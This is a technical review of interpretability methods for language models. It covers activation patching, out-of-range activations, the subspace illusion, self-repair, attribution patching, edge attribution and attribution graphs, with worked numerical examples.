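Activation patching has been used in GPT-2 XL to find the MLP layers involved in recalling facts. When the prompt was corrupted with noise, the effects had a clear peak around layer 16, as earlier researchers had reported. With token replacement, the peak nearly vanished. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers were patched together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

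A second experiment suggests why. GPT-2 small can complete *When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to* with "Mary", partly through attention heads called name movers, which copy a name from the text to the output. On ordinary prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" still leaves an ordinary sentence, and the heads attended to "John" instead. When noise was added to the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

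Zhang and Nanda then restored another group of heads, which normally steer the name movers. This recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement but only 49 percent of it after adding noise. They tentatively suggest that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing the information. They recommend token replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists.

The results also depend on which word is replaced. Replacing only the second "John" led patching to detect one of the three name movers, while replacing the first "John" and "Mary" led nearly every variant of the method to find all three. In a translation, replacing "black" would similarly reveal the components that carry colour, and replacing "dog" those that carry gender. An analyst who replaces a different word for each generated token will therefore see the important components change too.

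The results depended on the metric. With token replacement, patching at the last word of a fact's subject had 4.33 times as much effect as patching at the middle words when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. Using probability also hid components that worked against the answer. The original name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so patching could lower that average by at most 0.03. One attention head that reduces the correct name's logit scored −0.022 on probability, which was within two standard deviations of the mean, so the test missed it, but using the logit difference detected it.

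Patching several adjacent layers at once also sharpened the peaks. At its peak, the joint effect was typically at least 20 percent greater than the sum of the single-layer effects. A peak in such a plot shows the effect of patching the whole window of layers, and patching only the layer at its centre may have little effect.

GPT-2 is now an old, small model, so the layer numbers and ratios are mainly of historical interest. Later research has examined the concern behind the recommendation, which is that a patch can force a model into a state where it works differently.

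### Activations outside the normal range

Token replacement keeps the prompts natural, but the patched state can still be unnatural. Suppose two numbers in an activation always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that copying individual numbers in this way will eventually leave any natural range except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

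They also measured the problem in trained language models. Three common methods, including one that adds the average difference between two classes of input, produced patched activations that differed from natural ones. Copying a component's complete activation avoids mixing parts of two vectors, but the model still combines that activation with others from a different prompt.

A departure from the normal range is harmless if later layers ignore it. It matters when it switches on a part of the model that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues show this with a small network that has an activation of four numbers and three hidden units. The network reports class A if the sum of the units is positive. The third unit computes

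$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

Two class A inputs give the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two class B inputs give (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Three units read these activations, and the third unit is zero for all four inputs. To make the network classify a B input as A, an analyst adds the class A mean minus the class B mean, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to its activation. The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the third unit to 0.5 and leaves the other two at zero. The network then outputs class A, as intended, but through a unit that plays no part in recognising unpatched class A inputs. For the second B activation, the same patch works through a unit that does help recognise them.

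Such a patch can also have a delayed effect. In an extended version of the example, the network has a third possible answer, C, and also receives a context value from the text. When that value is low, the patched network outputs A, which looks normal. At 0.9 it outputs C, although the unpatched network would not output C at that value. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant change in behaviour. It is especially dangerous for traces because the context grows with every token. A patch could appear to do nothing for ten tokens and then change the output at the eleventh, because the new word combined with the unnatural activation.

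In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether an analyst can detect such cases. They planted artificial pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change, but a patch could activate them. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful patches had depended on them.

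An obvious way to check a patching result is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones, on the assumption that a greater distance means a less trustworthy result. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing in all four models, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Patches that worked through the planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than those that worked properly.

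A better check is to examine what happens after the patch. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later MLP neuron on natural inputs with the same answer, forced the neurons back into those ranges during the patched run, and measured how much of the result disappeared. The check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural, with scores from 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

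In the unmodified models, none of the successful patches that copied a complete activation relied on out-of-range neurons by this measure. This is encouraging for ordinary patching, but in the models with planted pathways, the test detected at most 2.6 percent of unnatural combinations. It also examined only MLP neurons at the final position, so it provides little evidence about effects that travel through attention to later tokens.

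The safest patch for a trace copies a complete activation from a closely matched prompt without scaling it up. Some researchers multiply activations by as much as 15, which makes unnatural states much more likely. If a jump depends on a patch, the analyst should repeat the patch in several contexts and check whether later neurons stay within their usual ranges.

### The subspace illusion

An analyst can copy only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, such as a direction believed to represent colour. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds this direction by training it so that patching along it produces the intended answers as often as possible. Such a patch can be more precise than copying the whole activation, but in 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that it can succeed for the wrong reason.

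The illusion requires an activation with one direction that varies with the input but does not affect the output, and a second, dormant direction that would affect the output but never varies on natural inputs. For example, let the activation be $(h_1, h_2)$, where $h_1$ is 1 for "black" and −1 for "white", and $h_2$ is always 0. Let the logit difference be $5h_2$. The component then encodes the colour but contributes nothing to the choice of word.

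Now the analyst patches along the diagonal, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The "black" activation (1, 0) has a value of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, and the "white" activation (−1, 0) has a value of $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Replacing the second value with the first gives

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,u = (0, 1)$$

The patch sets $h_2$ to 1, and the logit difference rises from 0 to 5. Copying the complete activation would instead give (1, 0) and leave the logit difference at 0. The diagonal appears to carry the colour to the output only because the patch uses the variation in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, which the model never does by itself.

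A search for the most effective direction can easily find such combinations. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that visibly affected individual neurons, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the share was 0.2 to 7 percent in GPT-2 and 47 to 76 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

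In a 2024 reply to Makelov, Lange and Nanda, Wu and colleagues disputed how often the illusion arises in practice. The planted pathways can't settle this, because Liu and Chen built them to be available. Their tests on unmodified models are more relevant. They excluded the direction that ordinary DAS had found, along with the strongest direction of variation, and trained DAS on what remained. In Pythia 6.9B, DAS still succeeded on 24 to 33 percent of examples on average, depending on the task. None of these successes relied on out-of-range neurons, and a simpler explanation than an illusion is that the model spreads the genuine information over more directions than the analyst excluded.

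In Qwen 2.5 7B, however, 49 of 154 such successes on subject–verb agreement did depend on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen treat these only as candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers could have compensated during the check. On balance, the evidence favours Wu and colleagues on ordinary patches in these models, but the illusion remains a real possibility for trained directions, especially after an analyst has excluded the most natural ones.

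An analyst who patches a direction should also patch the full activation. If the direction has a large effect and the full activation has none, the direction probably combines an irrelevant signal with a dormant one. The analyst should also fix the direction before computing the trace. If DAS learns a new direction at each token, it may find a genuine one at "est" and an illusory one at "noir". The search would then cause the resulting jump in the trace.

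### Self-repair

Self-repair can occur across components as well as within the softmax of a single attention head. When a component is removed, later components can make up for part of what it contributed. Measuring self-repair requires both the direct effect and the total effect of the removed component. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to a token's logit through the residual stream. The total effect is how much the logit changes after the removal, including changes caused by later components' reactions.

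McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, while it completed 1,209 factual statements. Compensation was strongest when they removed middle layers. Later components then restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 2 logits would lower the output logit by only about 0.6. Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the most likely token's logit, and that lowered it less once the removed layer no longer raised it.

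Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same tendency for individual heads on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the output logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

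Self-repair varies greatly between tokens, which is the most troubling result for a trace. Rushing and Nanda plotted single heads across 5,000 tokens and found little compensation at some and overcompensation at others, so removing a useful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 at two neighbouring tokens, and self-repair restores 0.4 at the first and 0.1 at the second. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.1 at the first token and 0.4 at the second, so the trace shows a fourfold jump even though the head's direct effect is the same at both.

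Rushing and Nanda point out that researchers can often tolerate self-repair when they look for a circuit, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still rank highest even when self-repair greatly reduces their measured effects. This reasoning doesn't apply to a trace, which tracks how one component's effect changes from token to token.

#### Rescaling by the final normalisation

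Some of the compensation needs no other head or MLP layer. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor $S$ that grows with the stream's length. If removing a head shortens the stream, the factor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains becomes larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

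Rushing and Nanda estimate this contribution at around 30 percent. Their calculation gives a share of the head's direct effect, although they also describe the figure as a share of self-repair. They capped the values between 0 and 100 percent and advise against reading the result as precise.

The formula's first term can change along a text because it depends on the token's existing logit, and it is larger where the model gives the token a high score. A component can therefore seem to matter less at tokens the model predicts confidently. Using the logit difference reduces this problem because the difference replaces the full logit in that term. With a difference of 2, the term would be only 0.04. Freezing the scaling factor at its clean value removes the term.

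#### Backup and standing opposition

Several recent studies suggest that much of self-repair comes from mechanisms already active in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has started compensating for the loss.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar opposition in ordinary runs of models from five of seven open families. Each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed the previous layer's output, and the strength of this correction depended on that output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of corrections varied by token, from an average of 7.6 at "sustainability" to 12.4 at a line break. They didn't measure removal effects token by token, but their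 counts give a reason to be cautious about jumps at line breaks, numbers and punctuation, where corrections were common.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues more generally that the model is always able to compensate, and that any removal triggers this to some degree. In this view, zero, mean and resample ablation are the same intervention at different strengths, and the strength depends on the text. This is a problem for a trace even without self-repair. If a head contributes 3.0 at one token and 1.2 at the next, and its average is 1.0, zero ablation removes 3.0 and then 1.2, while mean ablation removes 2.0 and then 0.2. The trace therefore falls by a factor of 2.5 under zero ablation and by a factor of 10 under mean ablation.

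GPT-2 small also has eight well-documented backup heads, which copy names when the usual name movers are missing, so standing opposition doesn't account for everything. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing each head from the intact model hardly distinguishes these eight from the others, with a score of 0.60 where 0.5 is chance. When the analyst first removes the three main name movers and then ranks the other heads by how much their importance grows, the score rises to 0.94.

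Whether a backup responds also depends on how the analyst removes the original component. Path patching cuts only the connection between two chosen components and leaves the rest of the model's input intact. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment in which backup heads contributed more after a set of retrieval heads was completely removed, but hardly reacted when the direct connection was cut. The cut did increase the logit contribution of heads that normally suppress copied words. Path patching can therefore reduce compensation without eliminating it.

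The safest approach is to report both the direct effect and the total effect at every token. If the total effect jumps while the direct effect stays flat, later components are probably reacting to the change. The analyst can then freeze the final scaling factor, remove the suspected backups together with the component, and check whether the jump remains. Resample or mean ablation is usually preferable to zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined, zero ablation reduced the scaling factor on every token tested, while resample ablation reduced it on 91 percent of them. The effect of resample ablation varies with the text that supplies the replacement activations, so the analyst should average over several texts.

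### Patching generated text

Most of the experiments above measured the next token after a short prompt. Longer outputs add problems of alignment and timing.

#### Matching positions

Patching copies an activation from one run to the same token position in another, so the two prompts have to line up token by token. If the tokeniser represents "black" as one token but its replacement as two, every later word moves by one position. A patch meant for the verb could then overwrite the activation of an adjective, and the result might look like a large effect. The analyst should compare the two token lists before patching and choose another replacement if their lengths differ.

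#### How the cache carries a patch forward

A patch in the prompt can affect all the text that follows. If the analyst overwrites the residual stream at "black" after layer 10, the keys and values at that position stay the same up to layer 10, but the model computes new ones from layer 11 onwards. It stores these in the KV cache, where every later token can attend to them.

Whether a patch persists during generation can depend on the code. If a program applies the patch while processing the prompt and then generates from the resulting cache, the patch persists. But if it recomputes the whole text at every step and applies the patch only once, the patch disappears at the second step, which would make the trace drop sharply for reasons unrelated to the model.

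Patching a generated token, such as "est" before "noir", changes the prediction of the next token but also leaves altered keys and values in the cache for later tokens. To measure only the effect on "noir", the analyst has to restore the original cache entries before continuing. For a lasting intervention, the analyst can check the result by comparing generation from the cache with a full recomputation that applies the same patch at every step. The logits should agree apart from rounding.

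#### When the continuation changes

A successful patch may also change what the model writes, for example from *Le chien est noir* to *Le chien est de couleur blanche*. The fourth generated token is "noir" in the first text and "de" in the second, so subtracting their scores or copying activations from one to the other pairs unrelated computations.

Replaying one fixed text avoids this, as it does in attribution to input tokens. But with clean and corrupted prompts, the fixed text will eventually contradict one of them. *Le chien est* fits both a black dog and a white one, so there is no problem up to and including the prediction of "noir". After that, the corrupted run contains a prompt about a white dog and a translation that calls it black.

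This contradiction can produce a jump in the normalised effect. Suppose the text continues with a second sentence that repeats "noir". At the first "noir", the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. At the second, the corrupted run can copy the colour from the French text, so the logit differences might be 6 and 5. A patch that adds 0.5 to the logit difference in both places has a normalised effect of 0.06 at the first "noir" and 0.5 at the second. The component appears eight times as important at the second "noir" because the two runs differ less there.

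To deal with this, the analyst can either stop the comparison at the first generated token that differs between the prompts or pair each prompt with its own translation. The second method requires the two translations to align, so that *Il est noir* in the clean run corresponds to *Il est blanc* in the corrupted run. The difference between the runs then includes the influence of the earlier French words as well as the prompt. This changes what the comparison measures, so the analyst should not switch between the two methods within one trace.

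When a model writes its answer freely, comparing the patched and unpatched outputs position by position makes little sense after the first token that differs. It is better to sample many continuations with and without the patch and compare an outcome that doesn't depend on position, such as how often the answer names the right colour. This can show that the patched component affects the answer, but not at which token it acted.

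With a fixed text, one patched pass shows how a change in the prompt affects every later token. Testing each component at each token's own position takes many more passes. For the 512 heads of Llama 3.2 1B and a text of 100 tokens, it takes 51,200, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects first.

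## Fast approximations to patching and attribution graphs

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components from a single gradient calculation, instead of using a separate run for each one. Researchers have extended it to the connections between components, and attribution graphs use a related calculation to trace a prediction back through learned features. These methods make component traces practical to compute, but their errors can change from one token to the next.

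### Attribution patching

The method, which Nanda (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching*, needs one forward pass on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass through the corrupted run. For a component with activation $a$ and a target $M$, such as a logit difference, the estimated effect of restoring the clean activation is

$$\hat\Delta = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot \nabla_a M\big|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

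Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the distance the patch moves the activation by the slope of the target at the activation's original value. The backward pass gives the slope for every component, leaving only the multiplication. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold speed-up over patching each of the 1,200 heads at each position.

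The gain is smaller for a trace because each generated token needs its own backward pass. For the 100-token text in Llama 3.2 1B, 2 forward and 100 backward passes replace the 51,200 patched passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the trace still needs about 250 times less compute.

In GPT-2 small, the estimates agreed well with exact patching for head outputs and for the queries, keys and values inside heads. They were poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer. A linear estimate works best for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large change. Nanda therefore recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then running exact patching on the highest-scoring components.

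That advice doesn't help if an important component scores too low to be on the list. Suppose an attention head adds 5 times its weight on "black" to the logit difference. Only one other position competes for the weight. It has an attention logit of 0 and adds nothing to the logit difference. Restoring the head's clean query raises the attention logit of "black" by 8 at each of two neighbouring tokens, but from different starting values.

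| | Attention logit, corrupted → clean | Actual effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | −6 → 2 | 4.39 | 0.10 |
| Second token | −2 → 6 | 4.39 | 4.20 |

At −6 the softmax is almost flat, so the estimate misses nearly all of the effect at the first token. The trace then rises more than 40-fold, although the patch has the same effect at both tokens. If the analyst took the gradient in the clean run instead, the estimates would be 4.20 and 0.10, and the trace would fall. Comparing both versions takes little compute and can therefore be a quick way to reveal such errors. Where they disagree strongly, the analyst should patch the component exactly.

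### Saturation and cancellation

AtP\* (Kramár, Lieberum, Shah and Nanda, 2024) identifies two ways attribution patching can overlook important components. One is the saturation in the example above. To correct for it, AtP\* recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after the attention weights. In the example, the weight rises by 0.878 and the gradient with respect to the weight is 5, so the corrected estimate is 4.39 at both tokens.

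The other failure is cancellation, where opposing effects nearly offset each other. Suppose a head's direct contribution to the logit difference is 2.0, and the gradient-based estimate of a later layer's response is −1.9, giving a total estimate of 0.1. If the later layer's true response is only −1.2, the true total effect is 0.8. An error of 0.7 would matter little in an estimate of 5, but here it accounts for most of the true effect. Small changes in either term from token to token can also make the estimate change substantially or flip sign.

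AtP\* finds such components by repeating the backward pass while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If it made four such passes and only one of them blocked the responding layer, the estimates would be 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0. Their average would be 0.575, which is large enough to flag the head. But the average has no sign and doesn't estimate the actual effect, so it is better for shortlisting components than for plotting a trace.

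Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the error more generally. With $\delta$ for the change in activation, the true effect is

$$\Delta = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \Phi$$

where $H$ describes how the slopes change near the starting point (the curvature) and $\Phi$ is whatever remains. They use the curvature term both to correct the estimate and to judge its reliability:

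$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

An $\tilde R$ near 0 suggests that the straight-line estimate is sound, and one near 1 means that curvature could double or cancel it. At the first token of the attention example, $\tilde R$ is about 4, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. The correction raises the estimate only from 0.10 to 0.49, while the true value is 4.39. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives 4.60.

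Zhang and Wang measured the error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the full range of effects. Some of their results follow. In the name task, a model completes a sentence about John and Mary.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
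| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The benefit depends heavily on the task. For factual recall, where the corrupted prompt contains a random token, even five steps remove almost none of the error. The paper's text reports that the one-step correction reduces the error for attention heads by 72 to 90 percent, but in its main table only one of the 14 reductions exceeds 62 percent, and in one case the error more than doubles.

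In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 had the seventh-largest effect by exact patching, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its $\tilde R$ was 1.32, above the recommended threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved the head up to 12th. On Pythia 410M, flagging components above that threshold caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large.

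Once the analyst has a shortlist of a few suspicious heads around a jump, exact patching is more accurate than the correction and takes less compute. It takes one forward pass per head, while the correction needs at least one extra backward pass per head. The reliability score needs the same extra passes because it uses the same curvature term.

Zhang and Wang argue that earlier corrections, including AtP\* and the GIM method of Edin and colleagues, are incomplete because they consider only local curvature. This is true of recomputing one softmax, but blocking gradients through later layers does address how the rest of the network responds. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their comparison, so its accuracy relative to their method is unknown.

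### Scoring connections

A mechanism can change even if the same components remain active. For example, a head might send information about "black" to one MLP layer at one token and to another MLP layer at the next. Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy, looks for such changes by scoring the connection from a sending component $u$ to a receiving component $v$:

$$\mathrm{EAP}(u \to v) = (a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}})\cdot \nabla_{v} M\big|_{\text{clean}}$$

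Here $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to the input of the receiver $v$. The formula works because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a change in $u$'s output directly changes $v$'s input. This version estimates the effect of removing clean information, whereas Nanda's formula estimates the effect of restoring it.

EAP also has the problem of flat regions. EAP-IG (Hanna et al., 2024) addresses it as integrated gradients does, by averaging the receiver's gradient over several points between the two inputs. For the attention logit in the earlier example, averaging over five points changes the estimate at the first token from 0.10 to 4.71. *MINAR* (2026), which adapts both methods to networks that process graphs, notes that EAP-IG with $m$ points takes $m$ times as long as EAP.

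Two implementation details can affect a trace. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that, in a widely used implementation, EAP takes the gradient at the original input but EAP-IG with one step takes it at the counterfactual input. These settings would give very different scores in the attention example, although they sound equivalent. Standard circuits also combine a component's scores from all positions in the text, but an analyst studying a jump needs to keep the positions separate, as Haklay and colleagues do in a variant called PEAP.

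*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes another variant, EAP-IG-KL, which targets the divergence between the model's original and altered output distributions, so the analyst doesn't have to choose two candidate tokens. Averaging over several points is essential with this target because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. Its gradient in the clean run is therefore zero, and plain EAP would score every edge zero. All these variants still need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one.

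### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common test for methods that find circuits. Each method ranks the edges of a model, and the test keeps the top-ranked ones at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. Everything outside the circuit receives its activation from a counterfactual prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ within the full model $N$ is

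$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit produces the same logit difference as the full model. The benchmark's distance score, CMD, is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better. A companion score, CPR, is the area under the curve and rewards methods that find components which help the model perform the task.

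The table shows CMD for some methods. The first four columns are for the name task, and the last two are for multiple-choice questions about colours and harder science questions.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Colours, Llama | Science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | – |
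| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, mixed inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, mixed activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with mixed inputs performs best on average. On CMD, though, its advantage over plain EAP comes from the name task on Qwen. Averaged over all eleven combinations of model and task, EAP-IG scores 0.068 and plain EAP 0.075 (lower is better), but without that case plain EAP is slightly ahead. Both are far better than ranking whole components, partly because including a component brings in all its outgoing edges.

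Exact patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was slow, which may explain part of the gap. Exact patching also tests each edge separately, so it can miss redundant edges, while the benchmark removes many edges together. Estimating single patches accurately and finding a faithful circuit are therefore different goals. For example, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses GIM inside EAP to find faithful circuits, but Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimated individual heads' effects worse than ordinary attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks.

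CMD also gives little information about small circuits. It integrates over the proportion of edges kept, so circuits with more than a fifth of the model's edges take up 80 percent of the range, and those with less than a hundredth only 1 percent. The faithfulness of a particular circuit is a better test of whether its dozen edges explain a jump.

Later work has improved the scores and the selection of edges. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses different rules to pass credit backwards. On the name task, it matched exact patching better than attribution patching did, and it found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) obtained more faithful circuits by keeping edges with consistent scores and using integer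 programming to search for the best combination of edges, instead of adding them one at a time. In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* reported that its method, which learns scores by training, ranked first on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

These results concern circuits for a whole task, averaged over many prompts with short answers. A high leaderboard rank is a reason to try a method on a trace, but it doesn't show that the method assigns comparable scores at neighbouring tokens.

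### How attribution graphs work

Attention heads and MLP layers often perform several functions at once, which makes circuits built from them hard to interpret. Attribution graphs use smaller units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in 2025 under the name circuit tracing. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) identifies circuit-tracer as the open-source reference implementation.

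The method relies on transcoders, separate networks trained to imitate the MLP layers. A transcoder turns the MLP's input into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and uses the active features to reconstruct the MLP's output. Ideally each feature responds to one recognisable concept, such as colour words. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to several later layers, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) adds up the feature's effects through all of them.

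Building the graph for one output token takes four steps.

1. The analyst runs the model and replaces each MLP layer with its transcoder.
2. Because the imitation is imperfect, the analyst adds an error term at each layer and position, equal to the MLP's real output minus the reconstruction. The result is a local replacement model. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, it behaves exactly like the original, but only on this input.
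3. The analyst fixes the attention weights and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at the values they had in the run. Between one feature and the next, the model is now linear.
4. The program computes an edge from every active source to every target it can reach, and then removes the less important nodes and edges.

The weight of the edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

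where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ measures how strongly what it writes affects what the target reads. Suppose the target is the logit difference between "noir" and "blanc". A feature for black objects has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.8, so it contributes 3.2. If a feature for French text contributes 0.3 and the error nodes 1.5, the total is 5.0.

Such sums are exact in the replacement model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) states that a node's input equals the sum of its incoming attributions, though the sum may also need a constant term. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, collects biases and similar terms in a separate number. An analyst who omits this term may mistake a change in it for missing attribution.

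Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method cannot trace what produced the error. If the transcoder approximates the MLP layers well at "est" but badly at "noir", influence attributed to features at the first token can shift to error nodes at the second. The features then appear to lose influence because the approximation has become worse. Any trace of feature scores should therefore include the share of influence that comes from error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes two measures for this purpose, completeness and replacement sufficiency, which show how thoroughly the features explain the computation compared with the error nodes.

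Because a new token leaves earlier positions unchanged, an edge between two features at those positions has exactly the same weight in the graphs for neighbouring tokens before pruning. Only the new position and the paths to the new target can differ. If the weight of an edge between earlier positions has changed, the software or the settings caused the change.

### What fixed attention leaves out

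An attribution graph that holds attention weights fixed shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Suppose a feature at "black" would add 4 to the target if a head placed all its weight on that position. If the head's actual weight there is 0.1 at one token and 0.8 at the next, the edge from the feature rises from 0.4 to 3.2. The feature hasn't changed, and no node in the graph explains the rise. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* states that the direct effects are exact but leave out how features influence attention patterns. This is a serious gap when tracing generation, because a shift of attention is one of the most likely reasons for such a jump.

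In a follow-up from 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trace the attention logits as well. The query and the key behind each logit are both built from features. If feature $p$ at the current position has activation $a_p$ and feature $q$ at the earlier position has activation $b_q$, the logit splits into a sum over pairs:

$$e = \sum_{p,q} a_p\,b_q\,c_{pq} + \text{errors and biases}$$

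where $c_{pq}$ measures how well the two features match in that head. For example, a feature for "an adjective comes next" with an activation of 2 could match a feature for colour words with an activation of 3. With $c_{pq} = 0.5$, this pair adds 3 to the logit. The features at "black" stay the same as the text grows, so a jump in the sum must come from the query side or from the greater distance.

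This explains the logit but not the whole attention weight, which also depends on the logits of all other positions, including any attention sink. The number of feature pairs is another obstacle. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for each earlier token.

One edge can also combine the work of many heads, so its weight may stay flat while one head takes over from another, hiding the change of mechanism. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model use fewer attention connections, with the aim of making such routes easier to follow. In ten pruned graphs, the altered GPT-2 needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs than the original to account for 90 percent of the attribution. But the altered model may not use the same routes as the original.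 Attribution patching offers a partial check on the original model, since its gradients pass through queries and keys.

### Nodes that vanish at a threshold

A full graph can be too large to read, so researchers prune it. They usually estimate each node's total influence on the output by adding up all paths, much as CAGE does for tokens, and drop nodes below some threshold. A small change in influence near the threshold then looks like a change of circuit. For example, if the threshold were 0.05, a node whose influence fell from just above 0.05 to just below it would disappear from the graph.

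| Feature | Influence at "est" | Kept | Influence at "noir" | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | yes | 0.300 | yes |
| B | 0.200 | yes | 0.200 | yes |
| C | 0.051 | yes | 0.049 | no |
| D | 0.052 | yes | 0.049 | no |
| E | 0.049 | no | 0.051 | yes |

The two tokens' full scores are almost identical, with no score differing by more than 0.003, but two features disappear from the graph and a new one appears. The graphs share only two of the five features that occur in either, a Jaccard overlap of 0.4. If C was the only link between two other nodes, removing it also breaks a path, so the graphs can differ even more than their lists of features.

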